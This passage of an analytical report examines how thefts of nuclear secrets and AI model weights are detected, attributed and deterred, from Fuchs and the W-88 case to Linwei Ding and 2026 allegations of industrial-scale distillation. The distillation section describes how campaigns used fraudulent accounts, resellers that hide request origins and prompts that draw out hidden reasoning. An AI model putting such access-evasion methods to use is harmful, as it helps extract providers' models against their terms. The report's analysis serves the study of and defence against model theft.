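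The US Naval Research Laboratory's second system collected rain because rain washes fallout out of the air. At Kodiak, Alaska, the rain ran off a clean aluminium roof into a tank. Operators then added a chemical that made the radioactive particles clump together and sink. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes what they and their colleagues learned from the samples.

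They estimated the date from the mixture of isotopes. An atomic explosion creates many radioactive isotopes at once, in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If two isotopes decay at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and the ratio between them has changed from *R*₀ to *R*, the time since the explosion is

*t* = ln(*R*₀ / *R*) / (λ₁ − λ₂).

For example, half of any amount of cerium-141 decays in about 32.5 days, while cerium-144 takes about 285. If the ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 has fallen to three-quarters of its starting value, the explosion happened about 15 days ago. The laboratory's ratios put the Soviet explosion no earlier than about 24 August.

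The chemists also separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak samples. A colleague confirmed its identity by measuring the tracks its radiation left in photographic emulsion. Air Force analysts concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around the core, and that it had exploded between 27 and 30 August. The true date was 29 August, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

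The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and its analysts repeated this estimate three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. They did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. They had also failed to use some of the agency's own intelligence, including details of a German plant that made calcium for processing uranium.

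The test could therefore have come earlier than forecast because the Soviets had received help or because the forecast was poor. At a hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had found the best method without assistance. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, credited Soviet science. By then codebreakers had already matched a codename in the Venona cables to Fuchs.

The fallout showed what the bomb contained but not where the design came from, so it could not establish whether the design was stolen. A plutonium bomb that Soviet physicists had designed alone could have left much the same debris. People inside the Soviet programme knew far more. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the programme, telephoned an observer who had attended American tests and asked whether the explosion looked like the American one,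 which it did.

### The W-88 and Wen Ho Lee

The W-88 is a compact thermonuclear warhead that the United States puts on its Trident II submarine missiles. China held underground nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996. By early 1995, some scientists at Los Alamos thought the results so far pointed to a small, modern warhead like the W-88, and suspected that American secrets had helped China build it.

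In 1995 a Chinese informant approached the CIA with a collection of papers. One of them, a Chinese government document dated 1988, contained classified details of the W-88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant. Why China would want to reveal what it knew is still unclear.

The document was much stronger evidence than the tests. Independent teams trying to build a small warhead face the same physical limits and may arrive at similar designs, but they would not arrive at secret details of a particular American warhead. American officials now knew that information had leaked at least seven years earlier. They did not know who had leaked it, and the details had gone to hundreds of addresses in government, the armed forces and private contractors.

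The Department of Energy, which oversees Los Alamos, nevertheless narrowed its inquiry to that laboratory and to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there who had visited China in the 1980s. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1996. Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported the suspected theft.

Investigators then searched Lee's computer files and found that between 1993 and 1997 he had copied files used to simulate nuclear weapons onto an unsecured network and portable tapes. The originals stayed in place, and the earliest copying had gone unnoticed for more than five years. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, none of which accused him of giving the W-88 design to China.

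The government held Lee for about nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. Its case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to Lee for the government's treatment of him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee more than $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

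A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows strongly criticised the inquiry. It found that the Energy Department had misrepresented its experts' views to the FBI by overstating their agreement about what China had obtained. The department had also focused on Lee without properly considering other possible sources of the leak. The FBI had relied on this work for years without checking it. Nobody has been publicly charged with leaking the W-88 information.

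The wider argument was about how much China had gained. The Cox Report, published in May 1999 by a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, claimed that China had stolen design information on seven US warheads and that this had put its knowledge of thermonuclear weapons on a par with America's.

US intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained W-88 information by espionage and that spying had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they could not tell how much of its progress came from spying and how much from publications, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. Scholars at Stanford University argued that the committee had not supported its strongest claims. The Chinese government denied the theft and pointed out that much information about American warheads was on the internet.

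The agencies were right to be cautious, because the document proved that secrets had leaked but could not show what China's weapons would have looked like without them.

### What a private model might give away

A rival can benefit from stolen weights without releasing them. It could use the model for internal research, such as writing code and planning experiments, or let a military use it to analyse intelligence and find weaknesses in software. It could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers and release only the new one.

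None of these uses produces anything like fallout. Running a model takes chips and electricity, but their use looks much the same from outside whether the weights are stolen or not. Outsiders would have to notice something else:

- **A jump in ability.** The rival's products, research or cyber operations may improve faster than its known staff and computing power would suggest.
- **Familiar errors.** A new model may repeat the mistakes and habits of the stolen model that taught it. As the watermark experiments showed, a hidden mark can also survive this kind of training.
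- **Intercepted messages.** Engineers or officials may mention the weights in messages that an intelligence service can read.
- **A defector or informant.** Someone who knows where the weights came from may tell the victim's government.

Secret work sometimes becomes visible because the people doing it publish. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which showed that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. But these researchers were using distillation, which is common and generally legal. Researchers with stolen weights would have a much stronger reason not to mention them in a paper.

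### How much a jump in ability proves

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain rival has its weights. The rival then makes a large jump in ability. Suppose such a jump is 90 per cent likely if it has the weights, and 30 per cent likely if it does not. The probability of theft becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.33, or about 14 per cent.

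Out of 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have stolen weights, and 45 of those would make the jump. But 285 of the 950 innocent rivals would make it too, so most of the rivals that jump would be innocent.

The result depends heavily on how often innocent rivals improve this much. If only 5 per cent of them did, the same jump would raise the probability of theft to about 49 per cent. Estimating that rate requires a good forecast of what the rival could do alone, and the CIA's analysts in 1949 did not have one. If they had trusted their forecast, the Soviet test would have seemed almost impossible without spies. They would have been right that spies had helped, but partly for the wrong reason, because the forecast also ignored evidence of what Soviet industry was doing.

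A 14 per cent chance of theft is a good reason for the developer to search its own logs, though it does not justify an accusation. Google found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads as soon as it had a reason to look for them. If a search would find 80 per cent of thefts and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability from 14 to about 3 per cent. It would lower the probability much less if the suspected thief were a sophisticated insider who knew how to avoid the logs.

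### Distillation as a rival explanation

Chinese developers are known to have improved their models in another way, by distilling American ones. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said that distillation is commonly used to create training data.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

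| Company | Alleged period | American models used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen |
| MiniMax | No dates reported | Claude and Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 |
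| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

Much of the reported evidence concerns how the companies gained access. The agencies described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and "transfer stations", which resell access cheaply and hide where requests come from. If a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems switched to another. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek allegedly asked models to describe the reasoning behind their answers, which providers often try to hide.

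These details make a co-ordinated effort more plausible than ordinary heavy use, but they don't show how much each Chinese model gained. DeepSeek's original V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the American models the agencies listed. Some versions of GPT-4 could have helped with the originals, but the newer models could have contributed only to later updates.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state had directed the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice.

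None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, called distillation normal practice and argued that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports.

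The reply does not contradict the more specific allegations about false accounts and hidden routes, because a company can use a common technique and still break a provider's rules in how it gains access. China's Ministry of Commerce had taken a similar position in July, after the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries use the technique.

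Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, a US official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

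### Telling distillation from theft

Distillation can produce both a jump in ability and familiar errors, so those signs do little to distinguish it from theft. The 95 per cent chance of no theft in the earlier example could consist of a 57 per cent chance that the rival distilled the developer's model and a 38 per cent chance that it neither distilled nor stole it. If a jump is 40 per cent likely in the first case and 15 per cent likely in the second, the chance of a jump without theft is still 30 per cent.

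Suppose the rival's new model also repeats the developer's unusual errors, which is 80 per cent likely after either theft or distillation and 5 per cent likely otherwise.

| Evidence so far | Theft | Distillation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Jump in ability | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| Jump and familiar errors | 16% | 82% | 1% |

The errors make it very unlikely that the rival made its progress independently, but they barely change the probability that it stole the weights. A rival with stolen weights could even benefit from being accused of distillation, because distillation would be a less serious explanation for its progress.

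The developer can sometimes tell distillation from theft, because a distiller's questions can leave traces in the developer's records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it linked three campaigns to particular Chinese laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Just Security reports that these campaigns involved more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

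A rival that runs stolen weights on its own hardware sends no queries to the developer. It can generate as many answers as its chips allow and see reasoning that the developer's service would hide. If the rival's model clearly imitates the developer's and the developer finds no sign of large-scale querying, theft becomes a more likely explanation. But the rival may have hidden its queries by using resellers and false accounts.

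Timing could be stronger evidence, because a rival can't distil a model through a public service before the developer releases it. If the rival's model shares unusual errors with a version that the developer has never let outsiders use, an insider probably leaked the weights, a large set of the model's answers or the data that produced the errors.

### Messages and defectors

Intelligence about the rival could settle the question much faster than the rival's progress could. Suppose an agency has a 20 per cent chance of intercepting a message that describes the theft if it happened, and a 0.1 per cent chance of obtaining a false or misleading one if it did not. Such a message would raise the probability of theft from 16 to more than 97 per cent. But if the theft happened, there would still be an 80 per cent chance that the agency intercepted no such message.

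AI companies generally can't intercept a foreign rival's messages, so they depend on governments to do so and share the findings. Governments may take time to warn a company, because a warning can expose their source. The FBI limited its investigation of Oscar Seborer to protect the informant who had led it to him. Similarly, an agency might tell a developer to search its logs without explaining why, or wait until it has other evidence it can share.

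Governments have sometimes made public accusations without explaining how they know. Kratsios accused Moonshot less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, and wrote that the government had "information" about the distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Such an accusation may rest on an intercepted message, on records from an American company or on something weaker, and outsiders can't weigh it without knowing which.

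Informants can also mislead. The W-88 document contained real secrets, but if the CIA was right about the informant, Chinese intelligence chose what the Americans saw and when. A rival government could release a true fact about stolen weights to send investigators after the wrong employee or to protect a better-placed source.

The chance that someone reveals the theft depends on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 50 people has about a 40 per cent chance of coming out each year and would last about two and a half years on average. With five people, the yearly chance falls to about 5 per cent and the average rises to about 20 years.

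A rival can let thousands of people use the model while only a few know it was stolen. Most engineers only need to send it questions, as at the company that built it, and managers can tell them that another team trained it. The people who received the file, loaded it and chose the cover story would know the truth, but they would have the most to lose by revealing it.

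## Does the prospect of later identification deter theft?

The prospect of later identification probably deters some insiders who steal for money and plan to stay in the country. It is a much weaker threat to a state sponsoring the theft, because a court can jail the insider but not the government that receives the weights.

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of deterrence around 1960 in his work on nuclear strategy. Applied to theft, deterrence by punishment threatens the thief or the recipient with a penalty afterwards. It depends on attribution, because a victim can't punish someone it hasn't identified. Deterrence by denial makes the theft so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth attempting, and it doesn't require attribution. For example, a rule that two people must approve every request to read the weights discourages theft whether or not investigators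 could ever name the thief.

### What a delayed penalty is worth

A simple model shows how delay can weaken a threat. Let *p* be the probability that the thief is punished, *S* the severity of the punishment in years of prison, *T* the delay in years between theft and punishment, and *r* the yearly rate at which the thief discounts the future. On the day of the theft, the expected penalty is

*p* × *S* × e^(−*rT*).

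Suppose *p* is 50 per cent, *S* is 10 years and *r* is 10 per cent a year. A delay of eight years, roughly Fuchs's detection lag, gives an expected penalty of about 2.2 years. A delay of 1.6 years, Google's detection lag in Linwei Ding's case, gives about 4.3 years. In this model, shortening the delay from eight years to 1.6 raises the expected penalty almost as much as doubling the probability of punishment would.

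The actual delay before punishment is longer than the detection lag, because an investigation and a trial follow the discovery. Ding was sentenced 4.3 years after his first upload. With that delay, the expected penalty is about 3.3 years.

Delay also gives the thief time to leave. If uncaught thieves move out of reach at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the effective discount rate doubles to 20 per cent. The expected penalty then falls to about 1.0 year for the eight-year delay and 3.6 years for the 1.6-year delay. Logs can also disappear during the delay, which lowers *p* further.

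An insider who wants money will compare the penalty with the payment. Someone who would accept $1 million for each expected year in prison would want $2.2 million to risk an expected penalty of 2.2 years, so an offer of $10 million would be more than enough. A government or a large company could afford that, since training a leading model costs far more. Denying the insider a complete copy may work better. If the buyer pays only for a complete copy, and the developer's controls cut the chance of getting one from 90 to 10 per cent, the expected payment falls from $9 million to $1 million, which is less than the $2.2 million the insider would want.

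### Insiders who don't fit the model

Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied out of conviction. A long prison sentence might still have frightened them, but they were not weighing it against payment, and someone who believes in a cause may accept great personal sacrifice. Melita Norwood said decades later that she had no regrets.

An insider who plans to leave the country straight after the theft can treat *p* as close to zero. George Koval and Oscar Seborer left the United States and never faced charges. A foreign service may also threaten an insider's relatives, and the insider then has to weigh that threat against the risk of being punished for the theft.

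The model also assumes that the thief knows the odds of punishment, but only the perceived odds can deter anyone. A company that quietly improves its logging will catch more thieves but won't discourage those who don't know about it. Conversely, a potential spy in 1950 could not have known that secrecy would keep Hall out of court.

Preventing the copying has an advantage over the threat of later identification with all of these people, because a committed communist and an engineer about to leave the country both need the copying to succeed.

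### Evidence from ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied the certainty, severity and speed of punishment separately. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough additional crime to justify the cost.

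California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2007) estimated that this lowered their arrest rate by roughly a fifth, which is a real effect but a small one for such a severe penalty.

In his review, Nagin also distinguished between police guarding a place, so that a crime there looks unlikely to succeed, and police catching offenders afterwards. The evidence for deterrence was stronger for guarding, which is close to denial.

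More recent research on DNA databases provides better evidence that the prospect of later identification can also deter. Storing offenders' DNA makes it easier to link them to future crimes but doesn't make those crimes harder to commit. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø, 2021) studied a large expansion of Denmark's database and found that adding offenders to it reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent. The offenders knew the police had their DNA, so a developer that hopes for a similar effect would have to tell its staff that it keeps and searches access logs.

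The evidence that swift punishment deters is weaker. Nagin and Greg Pogarsky (2001) asked university students about a hypothetical drink-driving situation. The certainty and severity of the penalty affected their answers, but its delay did not. Some people would even rather get a punishment over with, which amounts to a negative discount rate.

Judges in a Hawaii programme gave probationers short jail terms almost immediately after each violation. An early evaluation found that these probationers were arrested for new crimes less than half as often as other probationers, which suggested that the speed of punishment matters. But when researchers tried the approach with more than 1,500 probationers in four other states, it did not reduce reoffending overall.

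The 10 per cent discount rate is therefore the least certain number in the model. If *r* is zero, the expected penalty is five years for either delay, and a long delay before detection weakens deterrence only by making punishment less likely.

Most of this research concerns crimes such as burglary, assault and drink-driving. Thefts of AI secrets are too rare to study in the same way. A well-paid engineer has more to lose than most offenders, including a career and perhaps the right to live in the country, so the threat of exposure may deter engineers more than these studies suggest. But a theft that could make someone rich is also more tempting than a burglary.

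### Linwei Ding's conviction and sentence

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, which is easier than proving that he worked for China. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that they did not need to show that a government had sponsored the theft or that Ding had disclosed the secrets.

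The prosecution still failed to meet it, mainly because of timing. Ding made his uploads between May 2022 and spring 2023, but much of the evidence about the Chinese government came from later in 2023, when he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

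Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. In June he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

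On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Both figures are well below the maximum of $250,000 for each theft count.

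The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

Other engineers who stole trade secrets have received longer or shorter sentences. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. A former Broadcom engineer got eight months. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project, got 18 months for what the judge called "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

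These sentences are far shorter than the ten years assumed earlier. With the same 50 per cent chance of punishment and 10 per cent discount rate, an insider who expects a one-year sentence after 4.3 years faces an expected penalty of only about four months. Catching the thief in the act would raise the expected penalty more than a modest increase in the sentence would. If an alarm made punishment 90 per cent likely, and the sentence followed 2.7 years later, as it did after Google found Ding's uploads, the expected penalty for the same one-year sentence would be about eight months.

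### Proving a theft and proving a sponsor

Google could prove most of the theft from its own logs, but evidence of a sponsor is usually outside the company. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. A foreign state that recruited an insider would have good reason to hide such evidence, and investigators can't search its offices.

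Ding may not have had a state sponsor, so the ruling does not imply that one escaped justice. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anybody. An engineer who wants to start a company and sell to the Chinese government poses a different threat from an agent who takes instructions from it, even if both copy the same files.

It does suggest that a court would struggle with a more careful thief, who would leave investigators less evidence. Ding promoted his company to investors and described his ambitions for China in a written application, yet this wasn't enough to prove that he meant the theft to benefit a foreign government. Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can itself undermine such proof.

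Hall's case had the opposite problem. Investigators knew which state was involved but could not prosecute him. To deter both the insider and the sponsor, a government needs enough evidence for a court to punish the insider and for its own officials to act against the sponsor.

### Sanctions on the recipient

Governments can impose sanctions without the proof that a criminal court requires. On 19 October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that one of the four was MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The other three were linked to MiraclePlus.

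The sanctions can hurt a company that needs American customers, suppliers or banks, but a company that does all its business in China would lose little. The sanctions on one of MiraclePlus's funds block any property under US jurisdiction and bar all transactions except imports of goods, according to the official listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

They also came late, almost three years after Google found the uploads and more than four years after the first of them. An investor who helps fund the use of stolen secrets now has some reason for caution, but a recipient of stolen weights could have used several generations of a model in that time.

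The United States first used this law in February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In that case, officials could trace what an insider had stolen to a buyer. Peter Williams stole eight software tools from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The tools exploited unknown software flaws, and the broker publicly advertised that it resold such tools to customers including the Russian government.

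China's commerce ministry objected to the October sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Punishing a recipient can therefore bring retaliation, which gives governments a reason to be cautious.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

A victim that threatens to punish a state has to decide how sure it needs to be that the state is responsible. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky (2020) modeled this decision mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model also applies to stolen weights.

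The model has one defender and several possible attackers. When an attacker gets an opportunity, only it knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees an unreliable signal, which may miss an attack, indicate one that never happened or point to the wrong attacker. The defender combines the signal with what it already believes about each suspect, and retaliates against those it thinks sufficiently likely to be guilty.

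An attacker will attack if its gain is greater than

*C* × (*a* − *b*),

where *C* is the cost of suffering retaliation, *a* is the probability of retaliation if it attacks, and *b* is the probability of retaliation if it doesn't. The second probability matters because a state that expects to take the blame anyway has less reason to hold back. If *a* is 60 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, the threat is worth 40 per cent of *C*.

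If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too. For example, if American officials assume that China is behind every theft of AI secrets, another state can steal them at less risk.

In the model, better detection usually strengthens deterrence, but not always. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is at least 60 per cent sure who is responsible. Its monitoring has produced 50 alarms that point to State A, and 40 of them are right, so it is 80 per cent sure and retaliates every time.

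The defender then installs a more sensitive system, which detects thefts the old one missed but is worse at identifying who committed them. This adds 50 alarms that point to State A, only 15 of them correct. If the defender can't tell the new alarms from the old ones, it has to treat all 100 alike. Only 55 are correct, which is below its threshold, so it punishes none of the thefts even though it detects more of them. State A would respond by stealing more often, which would make it a more likely culprit and bring back some retaliation, so deterrence would weaken but not vanish.

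Trying too hard to be certain who is responsible can also weaken deterrence. Suppose 100 alarms point to State A, 70 of them are right, and the defender retaliates every time. The defender then starts investigating each alarm more thoroughly. The evidence clearly implicates State A in 40 cases, and it is guilty in 38 of them. In the other 60, State A is guilty in 32, or 53 per cent, which is too few to justify retaliation. The defender now wrongly punishes State A twice instead of 30 times, but it punishes only 38 of the 70 thefts instead of all of them. If wrongful retaliation was a small part of State A's overall risk, stealing has become more attractive.

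Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky found that a defender strengthens deterrence if it reduces false alarms, detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker, or sets its system to report nothing where it would otherwise blame the wrong party. This supports a strict threshold for declaring a match between the fingerprints of AI models. A test that misses some stolen copies but seldom accuses an innocent company may deter more theft than one that flags every resemblance.

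The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. This is difficult for a government, because once the weights have been stolen it may prefer to avoid a damaging confrontation.

### Has naming the culprit deterred states?

The best case for attribution is that investigators try harder when more is at stake. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), Jon Lindsay argued that anonymity protects minor cyberattacks better than major ones, because an attack on a valuable target is more complicated, leaves more clues and provokes a larger investigation. A leading model's weights would be such a target, and the victim's government would probably use its intelligence services to look for the thief.

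Relations between the United States and China also provide some evidence. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, after Washington had threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply.

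However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges may have contributed, but China was also reorganising its armed forces, which FireEye thought had played a part. By late 2018 a senior NSA official had said publicly that China was violating the agreement. The pressure may have reduced hacking for a few years, or persuaded the hackers to be more selective and careful.

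The 2015 agreement would not clearly cover stolen weights either. It concerned theft for commercial advantage, but a state could steal a model for military or intelligence use, which governments generally treat as ordinary espionage.

Sceptics can point out that the five officers never stood trial, and that Moscow kept the bomb design after a British judge sentenced Fuchs to 14 years. A state that expects a large and lasting advantage may accept the loss of one agent and a diplomatic quarrel. It can also deny involvement, forcing the victim to choose between revealing secret evidence and accusing it without presenting any.

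Both sides could be right about different thefts. Public charges and sanctions might deter a government from stealing routine commercial secrets, because each theft is worth little and the penalties add up. They are less likely to deter a single theft that would close a gap of a year or more with the world's leading developer.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a stronger threat. It argues that any state that seems close to dominating the world through superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

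A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last resort, it could physically attack the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat already exists, since large data centres are hard to hide or defend, and that states should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

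The threat combines punishment with denial, because an attack would harm the targeted state and also stop its project. An attack would not require a court or proof of theft, since a state that used stolen weights as a shortcut to superintelligence could become a target because of what it was building.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states lack reliable signs of how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a dangerous breakthrough or attack a project that posed no such danger. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information. Cold War deterrence did not require it, but nuclear powers could at least count missiles and detect launches, while a better training method produces no evidence that is as easy to see.

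The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Mutual assured destruction discouraged states from using weapons they already had. MAIM would require them to attack each other's facilities to stop AI systems from being built, which is closer to preventive war. A state that doubted its rival would take that risk might go ahead and build the system anyway.

Sabotage is also a poor response to theft. Training a new leading model takes an enormous data centre for months, which gives a rival a target. A stolen model is already trained, and the recipient can keep copies in many places and run them on ordinary cloud hardware. An attack could therefore reduce how much the recipient uses the model but would be unlikely to destroy every copy.

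The proposal also conflicts with efforts to stop insiders. To know when a rival is close to superintelligence, states need sources inside its laboratories, so a developer that became much better at keeping out spies would deprive rival states of that information. Those states might then attack on suspicion alone, unless the governments found another way to monitor each other's projects.

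## What can be repaired once the theft is known?

Exposing Fuchs ended his access to secrets, but the Soviet Union kept the information he had given it. Five months before he confessed, Soviet engineers had tested a copy of the bomb he described. A developer that discovers its model has been copied can likewise protect its next model and prepare for what the recipient might do, but it has no reliable way to get the copy back.

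### What changed after Fuchs's arrest

Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, Greenglass and Rosenberg within six months. The British and American governments also learned from it roughly what Moscow knew. On 30 January 1950 Fuchs went through what he had passed on, period by period, with Michael Perrin, a senior official in Britain's atomic programme.

Clement Attlee's government then introduced positive vetting for people in atomic work, which meant investigating a person's background and associates. Until then, officials had mostly checked whether MI5's files held anything against the person. Kassimeris and Price (2023) explain in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* that Britain needed to convince Washington that it took security seriously. Britain had limited success, as the two countries did not resume full cooperation on nuclear weapons until 1958.

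The response to the theft also harmed innocent people. On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists, and it watched his closest colleagues for years. According to Kassimeris and Price, the new rules kept some scientists out of jobs that involved secret information.

Looking for communist connections had already proved a crude way to find spies. By May 1948 Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers over such connections, while Fuchs stayed on as head of theoretical physics.

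### How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project range from almost none to about three years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. In 1951, a US congressional committee put the gain at 18 months or more. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), questioned whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to work so hard to check the stolen information, though he accepted that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

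The estimates differ partly because historians disagree about what held the programme back. Fuchs's description could have saved years if the main obstacle was designing the bomb. But if the main obstacle was obtaining uranium and making plutonium, the design was of little use until the material was ready. The Soviet Union had the design in June 1945, but its first plutonium production reactor did not start up until June 1948.

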